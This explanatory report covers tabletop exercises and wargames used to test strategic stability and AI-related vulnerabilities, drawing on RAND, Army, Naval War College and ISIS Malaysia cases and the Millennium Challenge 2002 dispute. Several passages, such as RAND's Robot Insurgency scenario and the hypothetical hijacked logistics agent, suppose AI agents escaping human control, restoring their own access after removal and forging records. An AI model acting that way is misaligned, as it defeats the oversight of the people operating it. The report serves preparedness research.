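# Tabletop exercises for testing strategic stability and AI-related vulnerabilities in national security planning

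## What a tabletop exercise is and what strategic stability means

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people take assigned roles and respond to an invented crisis, without moving troops or using live computer systems. Governments, armed forces and research institutes hold these exercises to learn what decision-makers would want to know in such a crisis, what they would find missing, and where they would disagree. Many recent exercises concern artificial intelligence. The crisis may begin with an AI system that its operator no longer controls, or with a cyber attack that pushes two nuclear-armed states towards war.

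### A session from start to finish

*Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a short form of exercise run by RAND, an American research institute that has worked for the US military since the 1940s. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the reported runs, they act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security. Each player represents the interests of their post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator, who leads the discussion, plays the National Security Advisor and convenes the meeting.

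An expert then briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The players hear intelligence reports and public news, and can question the expert about both. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the United States should aim for, what it could do and what each option might lead to, and the group works towards a recommendation for the president. Each round of briefing, discussion and decision is called a turn.

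The second turn is set later in the story, a week later in one of RAND's scenarios. In the new briefing, the crisis has usually worsened, though sometimes it has only changed in an unexpected way. After a second discussion, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their first advice. Some groups also discuss what a government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

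Throughout, notetakers record the questions the argument depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) they found they lacked. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs (a run is one group playing a scenario once) and publish an after-action report, which describes what happened and what the organisers conclude from it.

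An inject is any piece of information that players receive during the exercise. The script of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), a two-day exercise about a smallpox outbreak, lists four kinds: briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Everyone sees a news clip, but a designer can give a memo to only one player, so that the others argue from different facts.

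An exercise may also need adjudication, in which referees decide the results of the players' actions by rules, expert judgement or chance. RAND's two-turn format needs very little adjudication, because the designers write the second turn in advance and use it whatever the players chose in the first. This keeps runs comparable, but the players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

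### Wargames, simulations and drills

A tabletop exercise is a kind of wargame. In a wargame, people's decisions shape the course of an invented conflict or crisis, and a red team often plays the adversary. The two terms are used loosely. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a one- to two-day tabletop exercise for 12 to 24 people as a wargaming method, and Smith and colleagues note that their exercises have also been called games.

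The line between a wargame and a computer simulation is clearer, since no person makes decisions while a pure simulation runs. RAND has built such simulations too. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes a program based on an "image" of how Soviet or American leaders think. The program made the leaders' decisions and could explain them. Such a program can rerun a crisis any number of times, but it contains only the ideas about leaders that its builders put in.

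In a live cyber drill, technicians defend working or replica networks against real intrusion attempts, and the organisers learn whether the staff can spot and expel an attacker. In a tabletop exercise, a briefing describes the intrusion instead, and the organisers learn who would want to be told about it and what those people would propose to do to the suspected culprit.

### Strategic stability

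Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up the arms that would let them do so. Crisis stability means that neither side expects to fare better by attacking first, even when tensions are high. Arms-race stability applies before a crisis, and means that neither side expects to gain a first-strike advantage by building more weapons or fears that its rival will gain one. Some writers define strategic stability more narrowly. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which opens a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines it as mutual deterrence in which rivals lack any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. This definition does not cover arms races.

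A small calculation shows how fear alone can produce a reason to attack. Take two states, A and B, in a tense confrontation that neither wants to end in war. If both hold back, A loses nothing. If B strikes first, A loses 100, in whatever unit one likes. If A strikes first, it destroys much of B's force on the ground, and the weapons B has left do 40 of damage in reply. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B is about to strike. Waiting costs A 100 × *p* on average, while striking costs it 40. A therefore does better to strike whenever *p* is greater than 40/100. The threshold is the ratio of the two losses, and it moves with the vulnerability of B's weapons, as these invented figures illustrate:

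| B's forces | A's loss if A strikes first | A's loss if B strikes first | A gains by striking when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in known, fixed bases | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Missiles on submarines that A cannot find | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| The same submarines, but A can cut them off from their commanders by cyber attack | 30 | 100 | 30% |

B can do the same calculation and work out that A would strike at 40 per cent, which gives B more reason to fear A and so to strike first. A can foresee this, so its estimate of *p* rises. Thomas Schelling, the American economist and strategist, analysed this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Submarines weaken it because a force that can survive an attack and hit back (a second-strike force) leaves the attacker almost nothing to gain.

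The arms race follows from the same figures. If B's missiles are in fixed bases, A can reduce its loss below 40 by buying more missiles to aim at them, and B has to respond. Extra missiles gain A almost nothing against submarines that nobody can find. A state that discovers a new weakness in its forces may also change its procedures. The roundtable's *Introduction* lists several such changes, including launching on warning of an attack and giving field commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. Each change protects the state's ability to retaliate but makes a mistaken launch more likely.

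The calculation assumes that leaders weigh probabilities calmly. The *Introduction* calls that presumption of rationality untenable, citing compressed decision times and the mental shortcuts people use under stress. A few people also have to judge *p* in a hurry from poor information, because missile counts don't supply it. An exercise can let an observer watch how they form that judgement.

### Command systems, attribution and escalation

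Much of that information passes through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warnings and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The cyber attack on the submarines in the table targets NC3. It leaves the submarines intact but stops the order to fire from reaching them.

NC3 can also fail without enemy action. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The *Introduction* retells the incident from the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on nuclear accidents. In the calculation, the false alarm raised *p* close to 1 at that airfield, although nobody's arsenal had changed.

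Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. A missile's launch site is a strong clue, but cyber attacks rarely leave evidence that clear. Smith and colleagues found that their players wanted incompatible responses depending on the culprit. If China had launched the cyber attack in the scenario, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps) had acted on its own, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks.

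Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Satellites and communication networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the *Introduction* warns that one side may attack them to win a conventional battle while the other mistakes the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways AI might contribute to unintended escalation. A system may malfunction, which the paper classes as an accident. Leaders or operators may intensify a crisis by using a working system inappropriately, which is inadvertent escalation. Uncertainty about how algorithms will behave may also keep states from signalling their intentions clearly, leading to a conflict neither side intended.

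### From political games to "The Day After"

Planners have put such questions to players for about seventy years. In 1955 and 1956 Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, social scientists at RAND, ran a series of political games in which specialists on a country played its government. Referees ruled on whether moves were plausible and introduced events that no government controlled. Schelling took similar games about a crisis over Berlin to senior officials in 1961, and later in the decade the Pentagon ran games about the war in Vietnam. An opposing team can raise some possibilities that a planner would miss, and Schelling's case for the method was that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him.

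RAND's "Day After" format dropped the opposing team. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, wanted to know how Washington's defence specialists would think about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. They considered a literature review, which would have covered only people who publish, and interviews, which would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire because they could not draw a random sample and because percentages would have suggested false precision. They also rejected two-sided gaming because each game might take a different course, making it impossible to compare the groups' strategies.

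The remaining exercise was a crisis in three steps, for teams of six to 12 advisers to the president. The first, "The Day Of", presented a critical change in the nuclear status quo, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. The second, "The Day After", covered the aftermath of nuclear use. The last, "The Day Before", took players back months or years to consider what policies adopted then would make the crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president.

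More than 200 people took part across four scenarios. Millot and colleagues chose the participants deliberately from government, Congress, the military, research institutes and the press. They did not claim statistical relevance but did claim to have found the major schools of thought in the Washington debate, which is about as much as such a sample can support. The format also lacked the surprise that Schelling valued, because without a red team the players faced only what the designers had thought of.

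Two years later, at the request of the US Defense Department, the exercises moved to cyber attack. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs between January and June 1995. The scenario was a conflict around 2000 in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and attacks networks inside the United States. The designers had considered three others, including a Chinese move against Taiwan, and chose the Gulf because senior players would find it credible. Over 170 people worked through successive versions. They coped easily with electronic attacks on the battlefield but had much more difficulty with attacks on the United States itself. Molander and colleagues concluded that the country lacked an adequate warning system to tell a strategic attack from espionage or an accident, and might not know that an attack was under way or who was behind it.

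Molander and colleagues also saw that players almost always came to view the danger as more serious as each exercise went on. This observation should be discounted somewhat, because they admit that they deliberately packed the most serious candidate threats into one short period, in a field with "no base of experience" for judging what was realistic.

Chapter 12 of RAND's *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* (2003) describes the format at greater length. RAND's current exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, keep the first two steps as turns and make the third optional. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

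### Why planners use exercises for AI

The AI crises that worry security planners have few or no precedents to study, and related fields offer little help. There have been very few nuclear crises. Cyber attacks are common, but the *Introduction* points out that particular cases come to light only occasionally, presumably because their effects were spectacular, so the known cases are probably not typical. Rich Girven, writing about RAND's AGI exercises, describes AI crisis policy as "still largely speculative" and sees the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into it.

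Because there is no agreement on what AGI would be or how its effects would appear, Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with it mainly by legislating in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents. A government can still prepare for incidents, and a game helps when researchers do not yet know which factors matter, because the players' questions and disagreements suggest possible ones. If four groups in a row stop to ask who launched the attack, improving attribution is worth funding now. This inference is stronger for needs that would arise in many different crises than for needs that depend on the details of one invented scenario.

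Exercises also have a diplomatic use. Shoker and colleagues list them among confidence-building measures for AI, alongside crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. States use these measures to reduce hostility and the risk of misreading one another.

None of this makes exercise results data about real crises, because nobody dies when a player recommends a strike. The *Introduction* raises a related worry about military AI systems that help interpret crises. Where real cases are scarce, developers may train these systems on synthetic records from simulations and wargames, and the systems may then assess a real crisis wrongly.

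## Matching the question to a format, players and referees

The sponsor of an exercise often has a worry, for instance that someone might hijack the armed forces' AI systems, but no specific question for the exercise to answer. Before anyone writes a scenario, the organisers need to know how the sponsor will use the result. That largely determines how long the exercise should last, whom to invite and how much a referee must decide.

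### Five purposes

An exercise can teach, rehearse a plan, explore an unfamiliar problem, test a hypothesis or win support for a programme. Many exercises combine several of these purposes, although a design that suits one may not suit another.

In a teaching game the instructors already know the lesson. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes *Pacific Strategy*, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second covers two one-month turns, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting. The instructors run a digital map that shows students only their own forces and the enemy forces they could realistically have spotted. Military students seem to like learning this way. *IPME 2024 Wargaming Preferences* reports that those who played *War at Sea* at the US Naval War College appreciated its value. But an instructor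 can adjust events to bring out a point, so nobody should cite the result of a class as evidence about a war over Taiwan.

A rehearsal needs a written plan and the people who would carry it out, playing their own roles. The organisers compare the players' actions with the plan. If there is no plan, a rehearsal can show little more than that, and the day would be better spent on an open discussion of what the plan should contain.

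RAND's AGI exercises are exploratory. Nobody knows the right response to a rogue AI agent, so the organisers do not score the players' choices. A mixed group of players helps because each may raise a question or a need that the others would miss.

To test a hypothesis, the organisers must state a prediction beforehand, play the game many times from the same starting point, and change one thing between groups, such as whether the players know who launched an attack. A single game, however large, produces only one outcome, which may be due to luck or one forceful player. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* describes a US Navy game designed with several dozen runs to compare.

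An exercise can also persuade. A vivid scenario with well-chosen guests may make officials or companies feel a problem and commit money or staff to it, but the sponsor should not then claim that the exercise proved the need. In practice, persuasion and testing are easy to confuse. In the classified Global 14 game of November 2021, US Navy leaders were checking their own decisions. Defense One's *Are Naval Forces on the Right Path?* (2021) reports that Admiral Mike Gilday, then head of the Navy, called the game a "gut check" on whether the Navy was moving in the right direction, including in what it would fight with.

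Sponsors also try to get probabilities from exploratory discussions. Suppose a minister hears that AI agents escaped human control in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, and asks how likely that is. The runs provide no evidence of this, because RAND wrote the escape into the script. Asking the players for an estimate afterwards would not help much, since they have just spent two hours imagining the event in detail. Charles Edward Gehrke, quoted by the naval blogger CDR Salamander in *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (2026), argues that people have judged wargames as forecasting instruments, or even as substitutes for empirical proof, ever since armed forces adopted them, resulting in a century of enthusiasm followed by disappointment.

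The opposite mistake is to use an experiment for exploration. Players in an experiment choose from fixed options so that the organisers can count the answers, and a player who thinks of a better option has no way to record it.

### What different formats cost and yield

RAND's two-hour format is about as easy to run as an exercise with senior people can be, so the organisers can repeat it with different groups. But the players have little time to get beyond their first reactions.

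The US Army used a slightly longer session for a narrower question. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI TTX 2.0 (TTX stands for tabletop exercise). They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks without pause and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. According to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, a text by the Army's public affairs office, the Army asked the executives to propose AI agents that would improve its cyber defence and to find ways round the weaknesses of old and unevenly modernised networks.

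The exercise therefore looked for usable tools as well as weaknesses. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to reflect on and improve, none of which was a specific product. The Army hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Its first exercise in the series, in September 2025, had brought together about 15 chief executives and launched Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI models to front-line units, automate budgeting and manage supply chains.

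Executives were good players for this purpose because they know what their companies can already do, but they also sell those capabilities. The Army had asked them for existing "AI-driven capabilities", so they were unlikely to conclude that it needed less AI.

The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a research institute in Kuala Lumpur, wanted to know whether government agencies could respond together to a cyber crisis. Its *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* describes an exercise in which policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives faced four fictional weeks of cyber attacks and disinformation at a politically sensitive time. Over three phases, they advised ministers and national agencies on what to do.

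Most players answered only for their own agency. They opened investigations but were unsure what should follow, and some asked whether the findings had to go through the Attorney-General's Chambers before the government named a culprit. The organisers also noted that attacks of this kind can spread within hours, while agencies usually take days or weeks to coordinate. It is unclear from the exercise why the agencies kept apart. The organisers suggest that the players may have wanted to stay within their assigned roles, or that the agencies may have no working relationships or protocols. A short interview with each player afterwards, asking whom they would call in a real attack, would help distinguish these explanations.

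The US Naval War College ran Global 21 for the Pacific Fleet. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (2026), call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. It had over 700 participants and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. The college's Global 18, which it combined with US Strategic Command's annual game on deterrence and escalation, was smaller, with 300 people over five days in April 2024, according to What's Up Newp's *U.S. Naval War College conducts nuclear warfighting capabilities war game* (2024).

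Global 21 used about 63,000 hours of participants' time, assuming each person worked half of every 20-hour day. A RAND session with 16 players uses 32 hours, not counting staff, so the same time would fill almost 2,000 sessions. Global 21 gave the Navy combat results detailed enough to inform the commanders' next orders, which no discussion could provide. A suite of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped referees work out whether one side could find and track certain ships. These tools required more computers, technical specialists, staff and floor space. An AI system called MAGE also searched the game's records for findings. Analysts kept these separate from their own findings, then compared the two.

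| Exercise | Players and length | Question | Main yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's AGI exercises | 10 to 16 people, two hours | What would leaders need in an AI crisis? | Recurring questions, missing capabilities and plans |
| Army AI TTX 2.0 | 14 executives with Army officials, half a day | Which existing AI tools could help cyber defenders now? | 19 points to follow up, possible pilots |
| ISIS Malaysia's cyber exercise | Agencies, regulators and businesses, under a day | Can agencies respond together? | Gaps in coordination and procedure |
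| Global 21 | Over 700 people, nine 20-hour days | What follows in combat from commanders' orders? | Detailed outcomes and a large store of data |

A larger game may still miss details that a smaller one would catch. Reese (2026), in *Wargaming for Improved Acquisition*, describes two prototype games about industry and supply, each for a single command of one armed service. Both revealed previously unrecorded responsibilities that the command would have in a long war. Reese thinks a large institutional game would probably have overlooked them because it is more abstract. He develops wargames and was arguing for more of them, but his point is plausible, since few players in a game about a whole war will ask who orders spare parts.

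### Choosing the players

RAND began its search for players with officials whose current or most recent office dealt heavily with AI policy. It then looked to agencies with security responsibilities that AGI might affect, people the invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI although it was not their job. Current officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. RAND wanted both technical and non-technical players because a real crisis would involve both, and it picked dates when it could count on at least ten players with varied backgrounds.

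Smith and colleagues give the make-up of the four Robot Insurgency runs. "Principals" here are people who have held the most senior posts.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
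| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 people with government experience played in run 4. So when Smith and colleagues say that "participants wanted" something in this series, they are mainly describing what researchers wanted while playing officials, except in that run. It would be interesting to compare run 4 with run 3, where nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, but Smith and colleagues mostly report whether a point arose in one, two or all of the runs, without linking it to the kind of player. They also made small changes to the scenario as they went along. With only one group of each kind, any difference might also come from the individuals.

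Research on political elites suggests that ordinary citizens can stand in for officials in some exercises. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 treatments from experiments conducted on both groups and concluded in 2022 that his colleagues exaggerate how differently the two make decisions. This helps an organiser who wants to study a general tendency, such as the effect of time pressure, and can recruit students more easily than ambassadors. It helps less with an exercise about procedure, because a student may weigh risks much as a minister does without knowing which office can order a power company to disconnect a control system.

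Officials can also reveal things about their institutions that outsiders wouldn't know to mention. Reese recalls that former senior defence officials who had played a university game on industrial mobilisation admitted in a panel discussion of it that they had rarely planned with industry while in office. Experts are better able to notice when an attack could not work as the briefing describes. Students and junior staff make good players for a trial run, where the organisers mainly need to learn which briefings confuse people.

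RAND's method of invitation also has a drawback. People who accept an invitation to a session on AGI, or whose friends in AI policy recommend them, are probably more willing than most officials to believe in a rogue AI agent. This saves time in an exploratory exercise, but to test whether a sceptical cabinet would believe the warning, the organisers would need to invite sceptics.

### Playing the adversary

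In the simplest arrangement, the designers script the adversary's moves in advance and nobody plays the role. The control staff can instead improvise those moves in response to the players. The most expensive option is a full red team with its own aims, intelligence and freedom to act.

A red team needs people who know the adversary well. EIN Presswire's *ONI Red Wargaming Bench* describes how the US Office of Naval Intelligence trains analysts to play adversaries through its own games, then lends them to Navy wargames. Red players also need enough to do. In *Why the Enemy Is the Hardest Role in a Wargame*, Gigi (2026) describes running a half-day session of *Hedgemony*, a RAND board game for teaching defence strategy, as game master. Halfway through, she noticed the red players idle and yawning while the blue team argued about its strategy. This is a single classroom anecdote, but it is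 worth taking seriously when an organiser has only two hours.

Red players also need to know whether to imitate a particular government faithfully, which suits a rehearsal against a known opponent, or to exploit any weakness they can find, which suits a test of one's own plan. This choice hardly arises for a rogue AI agent, because no analyst has studied one long enough to imitate it faithfully. Anyone who improvises its motives during the game is inventing facts about the technology, so the designers should settle those facts in the script, where technical reviewers can check them.

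### How a facilitator steers a group

The facilitator decides whose point the group takes up and when to end an argument. In RAND's exercises, the players also discuss a list of courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. The list saves time but can decide the outcome. A group given three kinds of retaliation and one proposal for talks will spend most of its hour on retaliation.

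If a senior player, such as a former deputy secretary, speaks first, a junior analyst may keep a doubt to herself, and the notes will record agreement. A facilitator can ask everyone to write down a preferred course of action before the discussion and collect the papers. The organisers can then compare each person's view with the group's and see who changed sides. Runs are easier to compare if the facilitator asks every group the same list of questions in the same words.

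Facilitators have less power over habits that players bring from work. ISIS Malaysia's facilitators told everyone at the start that they were welcome to coordinate across agencies, but the players didn't. The invitation makes this finding somewhat more convincing.

### Four ways to decide what happens next

When a player orders the navy to block a strait or tells a technician to isolate a network, referees can decide the result by written rules, their own judgement, consensus or chance. Many games combine these methods.

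Written rules treat every group alike, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. They work well for measurable things, such as how far a ship sails in a day, and badly for actions that the designers did not foresee. A computer model is a set of rules that most players cannot read. An article in War on the Rocks, a US online magazine on defence, warns that models of large conflicts contain hidden assumptions about uncertain matters such as the adversary's behaviour, and can give an illusion of precision. Models can also be slow to run. In the college's traditional games, referees work out the results of one turn before the next begins, usually overnight. Compton and colleagues found that complicated simulations may not finish in that time, partly because they can stop for a human decision. In Global 21, a few players served as watch officers and made such decisions while the model ran. Compton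 and colleagues also warn that designers may arrange the turns around the model's running time instead of the players' decisions.

An expert referee can rule on anything immediately and explain the ruling in a sentence. But two experts may disagree, and a referee may find it hard to rule against a superior. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes the Japanese game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game, which annoyed the officers who had planned the operation. The umpires cancelled the sinkings, but American aircraft sank the carriers in the battle a few weeks later.

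Under consensus, players and referees argue about an action until they agree on its likely result. This draws out what everyone knows, and the arguments may be more useful than the ruling. The method suits a panel of allies or technical specialists. It fails when two teams are trying to beat each other, because neither has a reason to concede.

Deciding outcomes by chance stops players from treating a risky plan as a sure one. If experts give a cyber attack a 30 per cent chance of success, the referee can roll a ten-sided die and count one, two or three as success. But if the exercise is run only four times, there is about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that the attack fails every time and no group has to deal with a successful one. Organisers who want every group to discuss the same problem should put it in the script.

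A fixed script can also cause problems, as ISIS Malaysia found. Its players started investigations in the first phase, but dropped them when the prepared situation reports for the second contained no results. The organisers recognised that their design had contributed, although someone reading only the notes could conclude that the players had failed to follow up. The organisers blamed the shortage of time and recommended a full day for future exercises. Preparing a few answers to the most likely requests would also have helped.

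### The dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about refereeing concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It was much larger than a tabletop exercise. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and others working in computer simulations. Congress had ordered the exercise, and the command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which superior information and coordination would let US forces defeat an enemy quickly. The scenario was set in 2007. A blue team of 350, under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, faced a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, had personally chosen Van Riper and told the press beforehand that the game was "free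 play" and that the red team could win.

Blue sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and merchant ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko, the strike sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper remembered it taking five or ten minutes. Kernan then had the control staff refloat the fleet.

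Van Riper set out his complaints about the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships had assessed the missile hits, but the control staff declared only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The simulation was then found to have prevented Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer recounted without any hits from those missiles and found that one ship, a cruiser, would have been saved. Van Riper writes that the control staff had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

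Van Riper reports that, starting on 29 July, his chief of staff received instructions directly from the exercise director for the red team to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb Blue's strikes. The director also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying this did not fit the character he was playing. On 5 August, after Blue's planners found they lacked the force to take four disputed islands, the control staff had the red garrisons on two of them surrender. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors of one future type than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper rates each flaw by its effect on the assessment and considers several, including the biased world news, minor.

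Kernan gave the command's side at a press briefing on 17 September 2002, in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. He described the event as primarily an experiment, with an opposing force that could think freely but was "not unconstrained". The services needed their ships and aircraft for real operations after the attacks of September 2001 and could spare them only briefly. He pointed out that live troops, unlike simulated units, cannot start again at once. Zenko adds that the live assault had to happen within a 36-hour window, with paratroopers and marines already waiting. Kernan also denied having approved everything in advance. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that "effects-based operations" and "operational net assessment", which Van Riper had criticised most, needed more work.

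U.S. Joint Forces Command came closer to Van Riper's position in its internal findings than in its public statements. Its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public did not see for years, presents the event as a test of a hypothesis through "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But Zenko quotes a passage in which the command admits that controllers constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted", and that this guaranteed a blue victory.

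Both men had a case, because the event had two purposes that required different rulings. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise an assault, and refloating the fleet let them do so. But as a test of the concept, the game had already produced its most important result. That result still stood after the restart, and the later scripted victories were not evidence for the concept. Zenko, who interviewed both sides, thinks the conflicting demands made some failure inevitable, but he still considers the experiment highly useful. Bell seems to agree. He called the loss of his fleet a "watershed" and set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

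The control staff could have avoided much of the quarrel by recording the sinking as the result of one run, announcing a second run for the live troops, and reporting the two separately. Organisers of much smaller exercises can do the same. They can agree before play on the grounds for overruling a result, and log the original result, the change and the reason.

### From a worry to a playable question

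"Are we vulnerable to hijacked AI?" is too broad for any exercise. Suppose the sponsor is a defence ministry, and a contractor runs an AI agent that orders the ministry's spare parts and books transport for them. The broad question then includes at least three narrower ones. Technical specialists can test whether an outsider could take control of the agent by trying to break into a copy of it. Analysts can use intelligence and records of past incidents to judge how likely anyone is to try. An exercise can address how people in the ministry would respond on learning that somebody else controlled the agent.

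A usable version might read: "If the ministry has good evidence that an unknown outsider controls the agent, which official can order it shut down, and what would that official want to know first?" This question focuses on a decision and the people who make it, and leaves out probability, which the exercise could not estimate.

The ministry has no plan yet, so the exercise would be exploratory. Half a day would allow two turns and an hour of discussion afterwards. The ministry could run the exercise three times, using the same script but 12 different players each time. Each group should include the logistics chief, a commander whose units depend on the deliveries, a lawyer, someone from the national cyber agency, an engineer from the contractor, and the deputy minister or someone who has held that post. As the ministry has only one logistics chief, deputies or predecessors would have to take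 that seat in the other two runs. A trial with junior staff a week earlier would show which parts of the briefing make no sense.

A security engineer and an intelligence analyst don't need a red team to prepare the intruder's moves. They can write them beforehand and agree on what would follow if the players shut the agent down, restricted what it may do, or left it running to watch the intruder, which are the three most likely decisions. Shutting it down might stop deliveries for four days, for example. During play, the same two people referee, using the prepared outcomes where they apply and their own judgement elsewhere. If they disagree, they should tell the players, because the ministry's real advisers might disagree too. They don't roll dice, because there are only three runs and a lucky throw could remove the problem from one of them.

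Before the first run, the organisers should write down what they would count as a weakness. They could ask each player to write down privately which official can order a shutdown, and count it as a weakness if fewer than ten of the 12 give the same name. They could also count it as a weakness if the contractor's engineer and the ministry's lawyer disagree about whether the contract permits a shutdown. If either happens in all three runs, the ministry can assign the authority or amend the contract without first settling how likely a hijacking is.

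## Setting the date and the timeline of the scenario

The ministry that worries about its logistics agent has a question and a list of players for its exercise, but no date for the scenario. An exercise about a hijacking next spring would differ from one about a hijacking in 2034, because the contract, the officials and the agent itself would probably have changed by then. Designers have to decide when the crisis happens, how fast it moves and how capable AI has become by that date. These are separate choices, but it is easy to make them all at once without noticing.

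### Date, timeline and capability

The setting date is the future date on which the scenario opens. It determines which laws, alliances, weapons and institutions the players can take for granted. If the ministry's scenario is set 12 months ahead, the lawyer can argue from the present contract. If it is set eight years ahead, someone must first invent the contract that replaced it, and the players may spend their time disputing the invented contract.

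The crisis timeline is the fictional time that passes during and between turns, and it limits the remedies players can use. With six hours between turns, they can telephone the contractor, restrict the agent or shut it down. With four weeks, they can also bring in outside investigators and renegotiate the contract. With two years, they can replace the agent. Notes from the six-hour version will record many cases of players lacking the authority or telephone numbers they needed, while notes from the two-year version will mostly concern money and priorities. A sponsor who sees only the six-hour notes could wrongly conclude that officials neglect long-term remedies, when the players had no time to try any.

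The capability assumption is what the designers assume AI systems can do on the setting date. For example, the intruder in the ministry's scenario might use an AI agent of his own. If that agent needs human guidance every hour, the intrusion moves at a human pace. If it can work alone for two weeks, it might redirect deliveries, forge the paperwork and restore its own access after a technician has removed it. The players would want quite different things in these two cases, even though the date and the timeline are the same.

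In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate the date from the level of capability. They describe five levels that AI might reach by 2030, from hardly any progress to systems far beyond human ability. They note in a footnote that they could have chosen 2027 or 2035 and kept the same five levels, with only the relative probability of each changing.

### A fixed date in the near future

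Smith and colleagues set RAND's AGI exercises only 12 to 18 months ahead to see what a crisis might look like soon, given how quickly AI is improving. They tell players to assume that technology, geopolitics, and the general tenor of national politics have not changed much, and that known vulnerabilities are about as serious as they are today. The facts of the current year still hold unless the opening briefing lists an exception.

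A start date close to the present suits a two-hour session, because nobody has to learn an invented history. It also makes the results easier to use. When a player asks for a capability that the government lacks in the scenario, the government usually lacks it now too and could start building it.

The drawback is that the designers advance the attacker's AI but not the defences. In the Robot Insurgency script, AI agents spread through networks worldwide that have roughly today's weaknesses. The same progress would also help defenders find and repair flaws, though perhaps not fast enough. The shortages that RAND's players reported are therefore those the United States would face if it did little for a year. It is reasonable to examine that case, provided readers remember the condition.

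The Robot Insurgency scenario also opens sooner than the general rule would suggest. Smith and colleagues date its first turn to late 2025 or early 2026, between six and ten months after the four runs, which took place over two months beginning in spring 2025. The dates would fit the rule if the designers counted from about the second half of 2024, when they may have begun writing, but this is a guess.

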